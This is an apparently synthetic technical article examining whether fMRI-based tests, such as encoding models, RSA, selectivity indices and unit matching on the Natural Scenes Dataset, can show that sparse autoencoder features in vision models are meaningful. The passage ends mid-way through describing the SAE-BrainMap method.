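# Can brain-imaging tests show that sparse autoencoder features in vision models are functionally meaningful?

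## Sparse autoencoders, brain recordings and what would count as validation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that describes the internal activity of a larger one in terms of patterns called features. When a vision model processes a photograph, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. An SAE learns to rebuild that list by adding together a few features from a large set, called its dictionary. Researchers use SAEs because many features seem to stand for something a person could name, such as blue plumage or sand, whereas the raw activations do not. Researchers disagree about which features reflect how the model works and which are by-products of the SAE's training.

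Visual neuroscientists have dealt with a related problem for decades. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in many thousands of small volumes of brain tissue, called voxels, each of which pools the activity of very many neurons. To interpret these recordings, neuroscientists developed methods for relating one population of responding units to another, and for finding the units that respond most strongly to faces or places. These methods can also be used on units that aren't brain tissue, so several groups have applied them to SAE features. They hope that a feature also found in the brain is unlikely to be an accident of the SAE. Whether that inference holds depends on how a bad dictionary would have scored on the same test.

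### From mixed units to sparse features

Single units in a vision model, the individual entries in its list of activations, are often hard to interpret. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. They found polysemantic units, which respond to things as unrelated as cellphones and rulers.

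A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has units by storing each concept as a direction across many units. These directions overlap. For example, a network with two units can represent three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. However these directions are rotated, each unit has a nonzero value for at least two of the concepts. The scheme works tolerably well as long as few concepts are present at once. If the hypothesis is right, finding the concepts requires recovering the directions rather than examining individual units.

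That is what an SAE attempts. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the $d$ activations that a layer produces for an image. An encoder turns them into $m$ feature activations $\mathbf{z}$, and a decoder turns those back into an approximation of $\mathbf{x}$:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma\big(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b})\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}^{\top}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}$$

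Here $\sigma$ is usually the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. Each row of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature in activation space, and the matching entry of $\mathbf{z}$ gives the feature's strength on this image. The dictionary is usually much larger than the layer. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained SAEs with 24,576 features, 32 times the width of the layer. In the simplest version, training minimises

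$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the feature activations, so every active feature increases the loss and most stay at zero. The loss contains no term for objects or concepts, or for what the model's later layers do with $\mathbf{x}$. Training therefore doesn't directly optimize features to be nameable or important, so if they turn out to be, that is an empirical finding.

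*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) notes that the L1 penalty also suppresses weaker features. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $K$ largest feature activations for each image. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch of images, so a busy scene can use more features than a plain one. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also appear often in work on vision models. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and train each one to reconstruct the model's activations by itself.

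How sparse to make an SAE is a judgement call. In one series of SAEs by Pach and colleagues, the reconstruction captured 31.3% of the variance in the activations at $K=1$ and 74.9% at $K=50$. They settled on $K=20$, which captured 66.8%. At that setting, the features miss about a third of the variance, and a brain test run on the features alone would not assess it. A layer also has no single dictionary, because SAEs can learn different features from the same data. This problem motivates *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

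### What coherent images leave open

The usual evidence that SAE features are cleaner than raw units is how their top images look. A feature's top images are the ones on which it is most active. Pach and colleagues quantified this with a monosemanticity score, which averages the similarity between pairs of images from a large collection, as measured by a separate image encoder. Pairs for which the feature is strongly active get more weight. In every CLIP layer they examined, the best raw unit scored 0.01, while the best SAE features scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer, the type of SAE and the size of the dictionary. Dictionary size doesn't fully explain the improvement, because about 90% of the features still beat the raw units when the SAE was no wider than the layer itself. Online workers also answered 1,000 questions about which of two sets of top images was more focused,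 and they chose the set with the higher score 79% of the time. Agreement was 55.7% when the two scores were close and 93.5% when they were far apart.

SAE features are also useful in image tasks. When Stevens and colleagues suppressed a "blue feathers" feature in CLIP, a classifier changed its answer from "blue jay" to "Clark's nutcracker", a similar bird without the blue. Pach and colleagues increased a "pencil" feature in the image encoder of LLaVA, a chatbot that accepts pictures. When they asked for a love poem, LLaVA wrote a poem about pencils.

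Still, a coherent set of top images is weaker evidence than it seems. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, computed the monosemanticity score for trained SAEs, an untrained SAE with random weights, and random activations. The score differed little among the three. They averaged it over all the features of an SAE, which is not what its inventors designed it for, so the result counts more against using the score to grade whole dictionaries than against the best individual features. The score also depends on the choice of outside encoder. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) found that encoders differ in anisotropy, the tendency to represent all images within a narrow range of directions, which makes any two images appear similar.

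A feature's top images also depend on which pictures are searched. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature for Brazil, active on the skyline of Rio de Janeiro, the national flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana. They then looked for a counterpart in DINOv2, a model that Meta trained on images without captions, and found one that was active on the same Brazilian photographs. But its top images in ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs, were lamps, so someone who saw only the Brazilian photographs would have misnamed the feature.

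Even a feature that agrees with human labels over thousands of images may be responding to something that often appears with the labelled property, such as a typical background. Klotz and colleagues tested for this by using an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, for instance the same bird with a plain breast and with a spotted one. They then checked whether the features they had matched to that attribute switched on or off accordingly. For one type of SAE, TopK, larger dictionaries agreed better with the labels on bird photographs but responded much less reliably to the edits. An observational test on natural photographs measures only agreement with labels, not response to a controlled change.

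### Tracking, use and sharing

People who call a feature real may mean any of three things. *Tracking* means that the feature's activity follows an actual property of images across the whole range of images, not just the top sixteen. Edited image pairs test this. *Use* means that the model's later layers depend on the feature to compute the output. Testing this requires ablation, which means removing or changing the feature in the running model and recording what happens to the output, as in the blue jay experiment. *Sharing* means that another visual system, either a second model or a human brain, has the same feature.

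For anyone who wants to understand the model, a feature is functionally meaningful when it tracks something in the input and the model uses it. A brain comparison directly tests whether the brain shares the feature, which this definition doesn't require.

A brain comparison cannot show whether the model uses a feature, because it compares only the feature's and the brain's responses to the same images. Deleting every layer of the model after the one under study would leave all the brain scores unchanged.

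Correlations with brain activity are only loose evidence of what a feature tracks. If a feature and a patch of cortex rise and fall together over thousands of photographs, something in the photographs is presumably driving both, which is some evidence that the feature is not noise. But the correlation does not identify what is driving them. For example, a feature that tracks shirt collars will correlate with a brain region that prefers faces, because collars and faces appear together in ordinary photographs. A lack of correlation is also hard to interpret. A model might have a perfectly good feature for JPEG artefacts or for the difference between two breeds of terrier, and there is no reason to expect a voxel for either.

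The case for brain tests is that a vision model and a brain, having different histories, are unlikely to arrive at the same unusual feature by chance. The argument is stronger when the match is more specific and when an arbitrary set of features would be less likely to produce one.

### The Natural Scenes Dataset

Most brain comparisons of SAE features rely on a single dataset, the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD). In *A massive 7T fMRI dataset* (2022), Allen, Naselaris, Kay and their colleagues describe how they collected it. They screened fourteen people, chose the eight with the cleanest data, and scanned them over a year in a 7-tesla machine, whose strong magnetic field gives a better signal than ordinary scanners do. The voxels measure 1.8 millimetres on a side.

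Each participant was supposed to see 10,000 photographs, three times each, over 40 sessions. Each photograph stayed on screen for three seconds, followed by a one-second gap. Participants kept looking at a central dot and reported whether the picture had appeared before. Four people completed all 40 sessions, and the other four stopped at 30 to 32 because of summer absences and the scanner going out of service. In total, the eight people saw 70,566 different photographs in 213,000 trials. Allen and colleagues estimated the size of the response in every voxel on every trial, and later studies analyse these estimates.

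Each participant's set had 9,000 unique pictures and 1,000 shared by all eight participants. Because of the missing sessions, all eight saw only 515 of the shared pictures three times, and those 515 have become the usual set for comparing people with one another or with a model.

All the photographs come from Microsoft's Common Objects in Context (COCO), a collection of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. That makes the NSD far more natural than older experiments with isolated objects on blank backgrounds. It also means that people, food, animals and vehicles are common in the images, and that objects appear alongside the things they usually occur with, such as collars with faces.

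### Predicting voxels with an encoding model

An encoding model is a regression that predicts each voxel's response to an image from numbers that describe the image. With SAE features as the predictors, let $\mathbf{z}_i$ be the feature activations for image $i$ and $y_{iv}$ the response of voxel $v$ to that image. Ridge regression chooses the weights

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}_v = \arg\min_{\mathbf{w}} \sum_{i \in \text{train}} \big(y_{iv} - \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_i\big)^2 + \alpha \lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert_2^2$$

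The last term keeps the weights small, and the analyst sets its strength $\alpha$, usually by trying several values on held-out data. The term is necessary here because a dictionary may hold 24,576 features, while no participant saw more than 10,000 images. With more weights than images, there are in general infinitely many sets of weights that fit the training responses perfectly, including their noise.

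For that reason the score comes from images that played no part in the fit. It is the correlation between predicted and measured responses on those images:

$$r_v = \operatorname{corr}_{i \in \text{test}}\big(y_{iv},\; \hat{\mathbf{w}}_v^{\top}\mathbf{z}_i\big)$$

No model can reach $r_v = 1$, because a voxel does not respond identically to two showings of the same photograph. The noise ceiling is the best score that the noise allows. Allen and colleagues compute it by assuming that a response is the sum of a signal, which depends only on the image, and random noise. The spread across the three showings of each image gives an estimate of the noise, $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$. Since they rescale each voxel's responses to a variance of 1, whatever variance the noise leaves over belongs to the signal. With $s = \sigma_{\text{signal}}/\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ and an average over $n$ showings, the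 ceiling, as a percentage of variance, is

$$\text{NC} = 100 \times \frac{s^2}{s^2 + 1/n}$$

In the visual cortex, the typical ceiling for three showings was 36% of the variance, or a correlation of 0.60. For a voxel with that ceiling, a model that reaches $r = 0.30$ achieves half the ceiling as a correlation but only a quarter as explained variance, so it matters which measure a study reports. The ceiling also depends on the number of showings. By the formula, it falls to about 16% for the same voxel if the analyst uses single showings.

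In their own test on the early visual areas, Allen and colleagues found that prediction accuracy closely followed the noise ceiling from voxel to voxel. A map of raw scores therefore largely shows where the scanner got a good signal. In the same test, a simple model made of Gabor filters, which detect stripes of a given angle and width, explained a substantial part of the responses, though deep networks did better. A positive score in these areas is therefore not much of an achievement for a dictionary of thousands of features, which should be judged by how much it outperforms a simple model.

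### Comparing similarities

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) needs no fitted weights. Instead of matching units to voxels, it asks whether two systems find the same pairs of images alike. For each system the analyst takes the pattern $\mathbf{p}_i$ of responses to image $i$ across all units or voxels and fills a table, the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), with a distance for every pair of images. Two common choices are

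$$D_{ij} = 1 - \operatorname{corr}(\mathbf{p}_i, \mathbf{p}_j) \qquad \text{or} \qquad D_{ij} = \lVert \mathbf{p}_i - \mathbf{p}_j \rVert_2$$

Since both matrices have one row and one column per image, it does not matter that one system has 24,576 features and the other a few hundred voxels. The score is the correlation between the two sets of distances, usually Spearman's, which compares only their rank order:

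$$\rho_{\text{RSA}} = \operatorname{Spearman}\big(D^{\text{model}}_{ij},\; D^{\text{brain}}_{ij}\big)_{i<j}$$

The 515 common images of the NSD make 132,355 pairs, and a full set of 10,000 makes almost 50 million.

Noise lowers this score too. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026) corrects for it by dividing the raw correlation by $\sqrt{r_{11} r_{22}}$, where $r_{11}$ and $r_{22}$ are the reliabilities of the two systems' matrices, meaning how well each matrix agrees with itself across repeated showings. A model gives the same output every time, so its reliability is 1. Because the reliabilities are estimates, corrected scores can slightly exceed 1.

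Object labels alone can produce a respectable RSA score. Allen and colleagues built a matrix from only COCO's 80 object labels. It correlated with matrices from the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, more strongly than with those from early visual areas. Any dictionary that separates object categories will therefore score somewhat higher, whatever its individual features are like.

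### Selective regions and selective features

The oldest of the tests asks what a voxel prefers. Early visual areas (V1, V2, V3 and hV4) are maps of the visual field, and researchers define them by position. Further along, several regions respond more to one category of image than to others, and they lie in similar places in most people. *Contrastive learning to fine-tune feature extraction models for the visual cortex* lists the ones that come marked in the NSD, of which these are the main ones:

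| Preferred images | Regions |
|---|---|
| Faces | Fusiform face area (FFA), occipital face area (OFA) |
| Bodies | Extrastriate body area (EBA), fusiform body area (FBA) |
| Places | Parahippocampal place area (PPA), occipital place area (OPA), retrosplenial cortex (RSC) |
| Words | Visual word form area (VWFA), occipital word form area (OWFA) |

Not every participant has every region. *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex* used NSD recordings to argue for adding food to the list of categories.

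To find such a region in a particular person, researchers run a localizer, a short separate experiment that compares responses to different categories of picture. The NSD participants saw grey-scale pictures of faces, bodies, places, objects and written characters, each on a scrambled background. A voxel counts as face-selective if its response to faces exceeds its response to the other categories by some threshold, and the voxels that pass make up the region of interest (ROI). Researchers can also run the same pictures through a vision model. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* did this with 288 images in each main category, and counted a unit as face-selective only if separate $t$ tests showed a stronger response to faces than to each other category. The same procedure can be applied to an SAE feature without change.

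Besides the $t$ value, a common index is $d'$ ("d-prime"), the difference between the mean responses to faces and to other images, in units of their typical spread:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_F - \mu_N}{\sqrt{(\sigma_F^2 + \sigma_N^2)/2}}$$

*Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* uses this formula for single neurons, and *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* applies $d'$ to the units of a network.

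Suppose a feature has activations of 0, 2, 3, 4 and 6 on five faces and 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5 on five objects. The means are 3 and 1, and the standard deviation is 2 in both groups, so $d' = (3-1)/2 = 1$. A two-sample $t$ test on these ten images gives about 1.4, which is far from significant. With the same means and spreads over 288 images per category, $t$ would be about 12. For groups of $n$ images each, $t$ is roughly $d'\sqrt{n/2}$, so it grows with the number of images even when $d'$ stays the same. This makes thresholds from different studies hard to compare. Dipani and Ratan Murty required $t > 7$ with 288 images, equivalent to a $d'$ of about 0.58, whereas *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* kept neurons with a peak $d'$ of 0.2 or more.

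The example also shows how little the index reveals about a feature's responses to individual images. One of the objects, perhaps a round clock, activated the feature more strongly than four of the five faces. A second feature with activations of 6, 4, 3, 2 and 0 on the same faces, and the same activations as the first feature on the objects, would have an identical $d'$ and $t$, although it ranks the faces in the reverse order.

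Dipani and Ratan Murty found this problem in real models. They ran the NSD's own localizer on 35 trained and 20 untrained networks. Units selective for faces, bodies and scenes appeared in the trained networks. No untrained network met the criterion at $t > 7$, and the units that passed a looser threshold did not reliably keep their preference on new images. So a strict contrast with a check on new images does rule out networks that have learned nothing. The researchers then compared responses to the 515 common photographs, image by image. The median corrected correlation between two people's responses, averaged over the voxels of the FFA, was 0.98. The face-selective units of the best network fell short of that by 0.32. Using different localizer images also selected quite different units in the same network, which hardly happens in brains. *Self-supervised learning yields representational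 signatures of category-selective cortex* guards against this by looking for units whose preference holds across several standard sets of localizer images.

Dipani and Ratan Murty also tested whether the selective units matter for predicting brain responses. When they removed every category-selective unit and fitted encoding models to the FFA, EBA and PPA, prediction accuracy hardly fell. Models that used only the selective units did substantially worse. A network can therefore predict a face region well even when its face-selective units contribute almost nothing to the prediction.

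## Which brain tests depend on the choice of features

After Dipani and Ratan Murty removed the face-selective units from their networks, the remaining units presumably still carried information about faces, mixed with other information, and the regression could recombine those units to recover it. The same could happen with an SAE. If each of its features is a mixture of the right ones, the dictionary as a whole may still contain all the information the regression uses. The SAE would then score well even though its individual features are wrong. A toy example with four images shows which tests have this problem.

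### Two dictionaries for four images

Suppose a model represents two properties of a photograph, whether it contains a face ($f$) and whether it contains text ($t$), and its later layers use each one separately. The right dictionary then has the features $f$ and $t$. A wrong dictionary mixes them:

$$u = \frac{f+t}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{f-t}{\sqrt{2}}$$

| Image | $f$ | $t$ | $u$ | $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
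| Portrait | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Book page | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Magazine cover | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Empty beach | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No information is lost, since $f = (u+v)/\sqrt{2}$, but neither $u$ nor $v$ stands for anything the model uses.

RSA starts from the distances between images. The portrait and the book page differ by 1 in $f$ and by 1 in $t$, so they are $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ apart. In the second dictionary they have the same $u$ and differ by 1.41 in $v$, which gives 1.41 again. The magazine cover and the beach are also 1.41 apart in both dictionaries, and the other four pairs are 1 apart in both. The dissimilarity matrices are therefore identical, and so is the RSA score with any brain region whatsoever. With a region that responds only to faces, both dictionaries score 0.50. (This holds for Euclidean distance and for the cosine of the angle between patterns. The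 correlation distance first subtracts each pattern's average across features, which can change when the features do.)

Ridge regression can't distinguish the two dictionaries either. For a voxel that responds with 1 to faces and 0 otherwise, the right dictionary predicts the response with the weights $(1, 0)$ and the wrong one with $(0.71, 0.71)$. Both sets of weights have length 1, so they incur the same penalty. The dictionaries' predictions also match when the penalty shrinks the weights. With $\alpha = 1$ and no constant term, both predict 0.625, 0.125, 0.75 and 0 for the four images, and these predictions correlate with the voxel's responses at 0.98.

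*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) gives the general argument for logistic regression, and it carries over to ridge regression. Applying the same rotation or reflection $\mathbf{M}$ to the features and the weights changes neither the predictions, because $(\mathbf{M}\mathbf{w})^{\top}(\mathbf{M}\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z}$, nor the penalty, because $\lVert \mathbf{M}\mathbf{w} \rVert = \lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert$. Every fit with one dictionary therefore has a counterpart with the other that has the same predictions and penalty. Rescaling every feature to the same variance before fitting can break this equality, although in this example all four features already have the same variance.

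Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Representational models*, traced the two blind spots to a common source. Ridge and RSA both depend on the features only through the inner products between images,

$$G_{ij} = \mathbf{z}_i^{\top}\mathbf{z}_j$$

and infinitely many sets of features share the same $G$. For example, the squared distance between two images is $G_{ii} - 2G_{ij} + G_{jj}$. They draw an awkward consequence for brain maps. Researchers like to colour the cortex according to which feature gets the most weight where, but a rotated set of features can produce a very different map from an equally accurate model.

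Regression without a penalty depends even less on the choice of features. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains that its result does not change under any invertible linear change of features, including stretching and skewing. SAE dictionaries often have more features than there are images, in which case only the penalty distinguishes one model from another. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte therefore treat the choice of penalty as part of the hypothesis being tested.

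Ignoring rotations makes sense when researchers want to know which stimuli a neural population separates. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) explains that they often care more about this than about what each neuron does. Two networks can encode the same geometry along different axes, and a comparison that doesn't allow for rotation would exaggerate their differences. But an SAE's contribution is its choice of directions, so a test of an SAE needs to take the axes into account.

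### Tests that respond to the change

The lasso is a regression that penalises the sum of the absolute weights instead of the sum of their squares. Fitting the face voxel exactly requires a sum of 1 with the right dictionary and 1.41 with the wrong one. At $\alpha = 1$, the right dictionary predicts 0.75 for both pictures with faces and 0 for the others. These predictions correlate perfectly with the voxel, while the wrong dictionary's predictions correlate at 0.91. This difference shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ approaches zero, because both dictionaries can fit the voxel exactly.

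The choice of penalty matters most when there are many features and few images. In one of Ng's simulations, a single feature determined the answer, and the classifier had 100 training examples. As Ng added irrelevant features, up to 1,000 features in total, the error with an absolute-value penalty stayed very low, while the error with a squared penalty rose rapidly towards 0.5, the error rate of random guessing. If a voxel's response depends on just one feature among thousands, a test using the lasso, which has an absolute-value penalty, can give a dictionary a higher score for containing that feature.

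But the advantage depends on the voxel. For a voxel that follows $u$, responding to faces and text alike, the lasso penalty would be 1 for the wrong dictionary and 1.41 for the right one. Any axis-dependent test favours features that resemble the voxels' responses, so it supports a dictionary only to the extent that the voxels' axes are meaningful.

RSA also becomes axis-dependent if the analyst fits a weight for each feature before comparing distances, a method Kaniuth and Hebart examine in *Feature-reweighted representational similarity analysis*. For the region that responds only to faces, the portrait and the magazine cover are identical, and the portrait and the beach are different. With the right dictionary, setting the weight of $t$ to zero reproduces this pattern and raises the score from 0.50 to 1. With $u$ and $v$, the images in both pairs differ by 0.71 on each feature, so the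 two distances are equal whatever the weights, and the score cannot rise above 0.50.

A selectivity test scores one feature at a time, so its result also depends on the choice of axes, but its threshold can be too low. The feature $f$ perfectly separates the two pictures with faces from the two without. The values of $u$ and $v$ overlap between the two groups, yet each has a $d'$ of 2. Both would pass as face-selective under Dipani and Ratan Murty's criterion, which amounts to a $d'$ of only about 0.58. But $u$ is exactly as selective for text as for faces, which a researcher would discover only by testing both.

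### Matching units one by one

The most direct axis-dependent test pairs individual units. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, describe the main versions. *One-to-one matching* applies to two populations with the same number of units, $N$. It pairs every unit in one with a different unit in the other so that the average correlation is as high as possible:

$$s_{\text{1:1}} = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \operatorname{corr}\big(\mathbf{x}_i, \mathbf{y}_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

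Here $\mathbf{x}_i$ and $\mathbf{y}_j$ are the responses of two units to the same images, and $\pi$ is a pairing. Reordering the units has no effect, but rotating them generally changes the result.

A dictionary and a brain region rarely have the same size. *Soft matching*, which Khosla and Williams introduced for this case, lets a unit divide itself among several partners:

$$s_{\text{soft}} = \max_{\mathbf{P} \geq 0} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\operatorname{corr}(\mathbf{x}_i, \mathbf{y}_j), \qquad \sum_j P_{ij} = \frac{1}{N_x}, \quad \sum_i P_{ij} = \frac{1}{N_y}$$

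They compare it to shipping goods between warehouses. The $N_x$ senders must each ship an equal share of the total, and the $N_y$ receivers must each take an equal share. When the populations are the same size, the best plan is a one-to-one matching.

Suppose a region has one voxel that responds to faces and one that responds to text. The right dictionary matches the region with a score of 1, while the wrong one scores 0.71 because each of its mixed features correlates with each voxel at an absolute value of 0.71. This is an instance of a general rule in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025). If each unit in one system mixes $n$ independent features equally, its best correlation with a pure unit falls to $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.58 for three features.

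Soft matching can favor the wrong dictionary if the region lacks some of the features. If the region has only the face voxel, that voxel's weight must be split equally between the two features. The right dictionary then scores $(1+0)/2 = 0.50$, and the wrong one scores 0.71. The test assumes that both populations represent the same things, which is doubtful when one is a dictionary for all kinds of images and the other is the FFA.

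Semi-matching avoids this by matching each voxel only to its best feature. The scores are then 1 and 0.71, in the right order. But Khosla and Williams show that semi-matching inflates the scores of large populations. In their example, two networks whose units are uncorrelated with each other both match a third perfectly, because the third contains the units of both. Soft matching gives each of the two a score of 0.5 against the third. A dictionary of 24,576 features similarly gives every voxel many chances of a good match.

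Longon and colleagues tested soft matching on small networks whose features they knew. They trained pairs of networks, from different random starting points, to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 units. The two networks in each pair mixed the features differently. With 16 or 32 units, their SAE features matched much better than their raw units did. The SAE score approached 1 with 32 units but fell with 8, perhaps because the two networks had stored few features in common. In trained image networks, soft-matching scores drop when the experimenter rotates one network's axes.

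The table gives the scores for the right and wrong dictionaries, using a voxel or region that responds only to faces, except in the soft-matching row, which uses one face voxel and one text voxel.

| Test | Right | Wrong | What it ignores | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.50 | 0.50 | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | Whether the same images are alike in the dictionary and the brain |
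| Reweighted RSA | 1.00 | 0.50 | Order of features and, without a penalty, their scale | Whether emphasising some features reproduces the brain's similarities |
| Ridge | 0.98 | 0.98 | Rotation and reflection | Whether the features together predict the voxel |
| Lasso | 1.00 | 0.91 | Order and sign of features | Whether a few features predict the voxel |
| Semi-matching | 1.00 | 0.71 | Order, scale and every unmatched feature | Whether some feature follows the voxel |
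| Soft matching | 1.00 | 0.71 | Order and scale | Whether both populations contain the same units |
| ROI selectivity ($d'$) | Unbounded | 2 | Differences among images of one category | Whether a feature prefers a category |

### How real dictionaries differ from the example

The feature $v$ is negative for the book page, and an SAE with ReLU outputs cannot produce negative activations. The SAE could keep $u$ and replace $v$ with two features, one for faces without text and one for text without faces. These features would have coherent top images, but the new dictionary is no longer a rotation of the right one. The distance between the portrait and the book page drops from 1.41 to 1, and the RSA score with the face region falls from 0.50 to 0.32. The ridge weights that predict the face voxel also grow, from a squared length of 1 to 1.5.

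Here RSA and ridge both give the right dictionary a higher score, but they can just as easily raise a score for an irrelevant reason. Suppose a dictionary lists the face feature twice, as $(f, f, t)$. The second copy adds no information, but it makes faces count for more in every distance, and the RSA score with the face region rises to 0.87. Ridge can split the weight between the two copies, which halves the penalty. Real SAEs often divide one concept among several similar features, so a dictionary could score well on a face region just because it has many face features.

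SAEs change the geometry of real models' representations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) compared models by how much their sets of ten nearest neighbours for each input overlapped, a measure that rotation would not change. The overlap was typically higher between the models' SAE features than between their original activations, though not for every pair of models.

One explanation is that the SAEs undo superposition. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) proved that when two systems encode the same $n$ independent features in $m$ units each, using different mixtures, their RSA score depends on the mixtures. For random mixtures, the score is roughly $m/n$ when $m$ is much smaller than $n$, so two networks that encode the same 1,000 features in 100 units each would score only about 0.1. In the simulations,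 such a pair could score lower than a less compressed pair that shared only some of its features. So if RSA is higher for SAE features than for raw activations, the SAEs may have separated features that the units mixed together.

Their evidence from real vision models is harder to interpret. For most of the layers they compared in DINO and CLIP models, one model's SAE features predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. But they had trained the SAEs jointly, with a loss that was lower when each model's features reconstructed the other's activations well, so the training itself produced some of this advantage.

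Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that the choice between strict and flexible tests matters less than it seems. Their argument depends on the ReLU that a network applies to its units. The ReLU leaves the values of $f$ and $t$ unchanged but changes $v$'s negative value for the book page to 0. No linear map, even with an added constant, can then turn $f$ and $t$ into the rectified $v$. (Any such map gives the portrait and the book page the same total as the cover and the beach, but the rectified $v$ totals 0.71 for the first pair and 0 for the second.) So if two networks match up to a linear map both before and after the ReLU, their individual units must match too, provided the task uses every unit.

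The theorem applies to a network's own units because the ReLU acts on them. An SAE feature is usually a direction across many units, and two SAEs trained on the same layer can divide it into different features without changing what the network computes. The exact version of the theorem also requires perfect linear agreement. Yamins and Nayebi extend it to approximate agreement, with weaker guarantees, but predictions of fMRI responses are far from perfect.

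### Similarity judgments and features that people understand

People's judgments of which pictures are alike are another comparison of this kind, since they concern pairs of images rather than single features. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, checked whether models that agree with such judgments also have features that people understand. They trained SAEs on six vision models. Two had learned from labelled images, two (DINOv2 and DINOv3) from images alone, and two (CLIP and SigLIP) from images with captions. For each of 559 photographs, they picked the three features that mattered most to a classifier built on the model.

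Participants saw a feature's top nine photographs, heatmaps of where it was active in them, and a synthetic image made to activate it strongly, then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new photograph. Earlier studies had asked people to choose which of two new images activated a unit. Colin and colleagues found a flaw in that design by replacing the most activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants still scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for another, above the 50% expected from guessing, apparently by ruling out the image that resembled the least activating examples.

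On a scale where 50 is chance, the clicks scored 86 for the larger model trained on labels, about 80 for CLIP and DINOv3, and 71 for SigLIP and DINOv2. In a companion task, participants described features in words and rated their confidence. They were most confident about DINOv2, whose features they were worst at locating.

A model's agreement with fine-grained similarity judgments, such as how alike two species of butterfly are, did not predict how well people located its features. The rank correlation was −0.41 on one dataset and 0.20 on another, and neither was significant. Agreement with coarse judgments, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, was a better predictor, with correlations of 0.84 ($p = 0.036$) and 0.71 ($p = 0.11$).

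All of these figures are fragile because they come from only six models. The click scores correlated even more strongly, at 0.91, with how tightly a feature's activity was concentrated in one part of the image, and Colin and colleagues note that this property may vary together with coarse agreement. The lack of a fine-grained correlation is also weak evidence. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) reports that fine-grained agreement was high in every model, which leaves little variation to correlate with the click scores. Still, this result means that a model can agree closely with people about which images look alike while having features that people find hard to locate.

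The similarity scores also compare models, so they can't show which of two dictionaries for the same model is better. Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE on each model from a different random start and looked for features with a similar direction in both. The share of features with a counterpart ranged from 50% for CLIP to 84% for DINOv2. Excluding the features without a counterpart changed the click scores by at most 3.3 points and lowered them for CLIP, so people could locate many features that the second training run did not reproduce.

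## Matching single features to single voxels

If a vision model and the brain share individual features, the most direct way to find them is to look for the dictionary feature that best matches each voxel. Ziming Mao and colleagues did this with a method they named SAE-BrainMap. They released a first version in June 2025 and presented a later one, *SAEs-BrainMap* (Mao, 2026), at ICML, a machine-learning conference. In its abstract, they propose brain activity as an objective guide for picking out features in a model. The 2025 version gives the most detailed numbers.

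### How SAE-BrainMap assigns features

The researchers used six vision models. Two were versions of CLIP, a transformer (ViT-B/16) and a convolutional network (ResNet-50). The other four were DINOv2; a transformer trained on ImageNet labels; MAE, which is trained to fill in hidden parts of images; and SAM, which is trained to outline objects. They trained an SAE on ImageNet for each layer of each model, using an L1 penalty. Each SAE has 16 times as many features as the layer has activations, so a transformer layer with 768 activations gets 12,288 features. For most models, the SAE received only the class token, a vector that summarises the image.

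They then ran each NSD participant's own photographs through the models and compared every feature with every voxel. Let $\mathbf{x}_i$ be a layer's activations for image $i$ and $\mathbf{w}_k$ the encoder weights of feature $k$. The similarity between voxel $v$ and feature $k$ is

$$s_{vk} = \cos(\tilde{\mathbf{y}}_v, \tilde{\mathbf{a}}_k), \qquad a_{ik} = \mathbf{w}_k^{\top}\mathbf{x}_i + b_k$$

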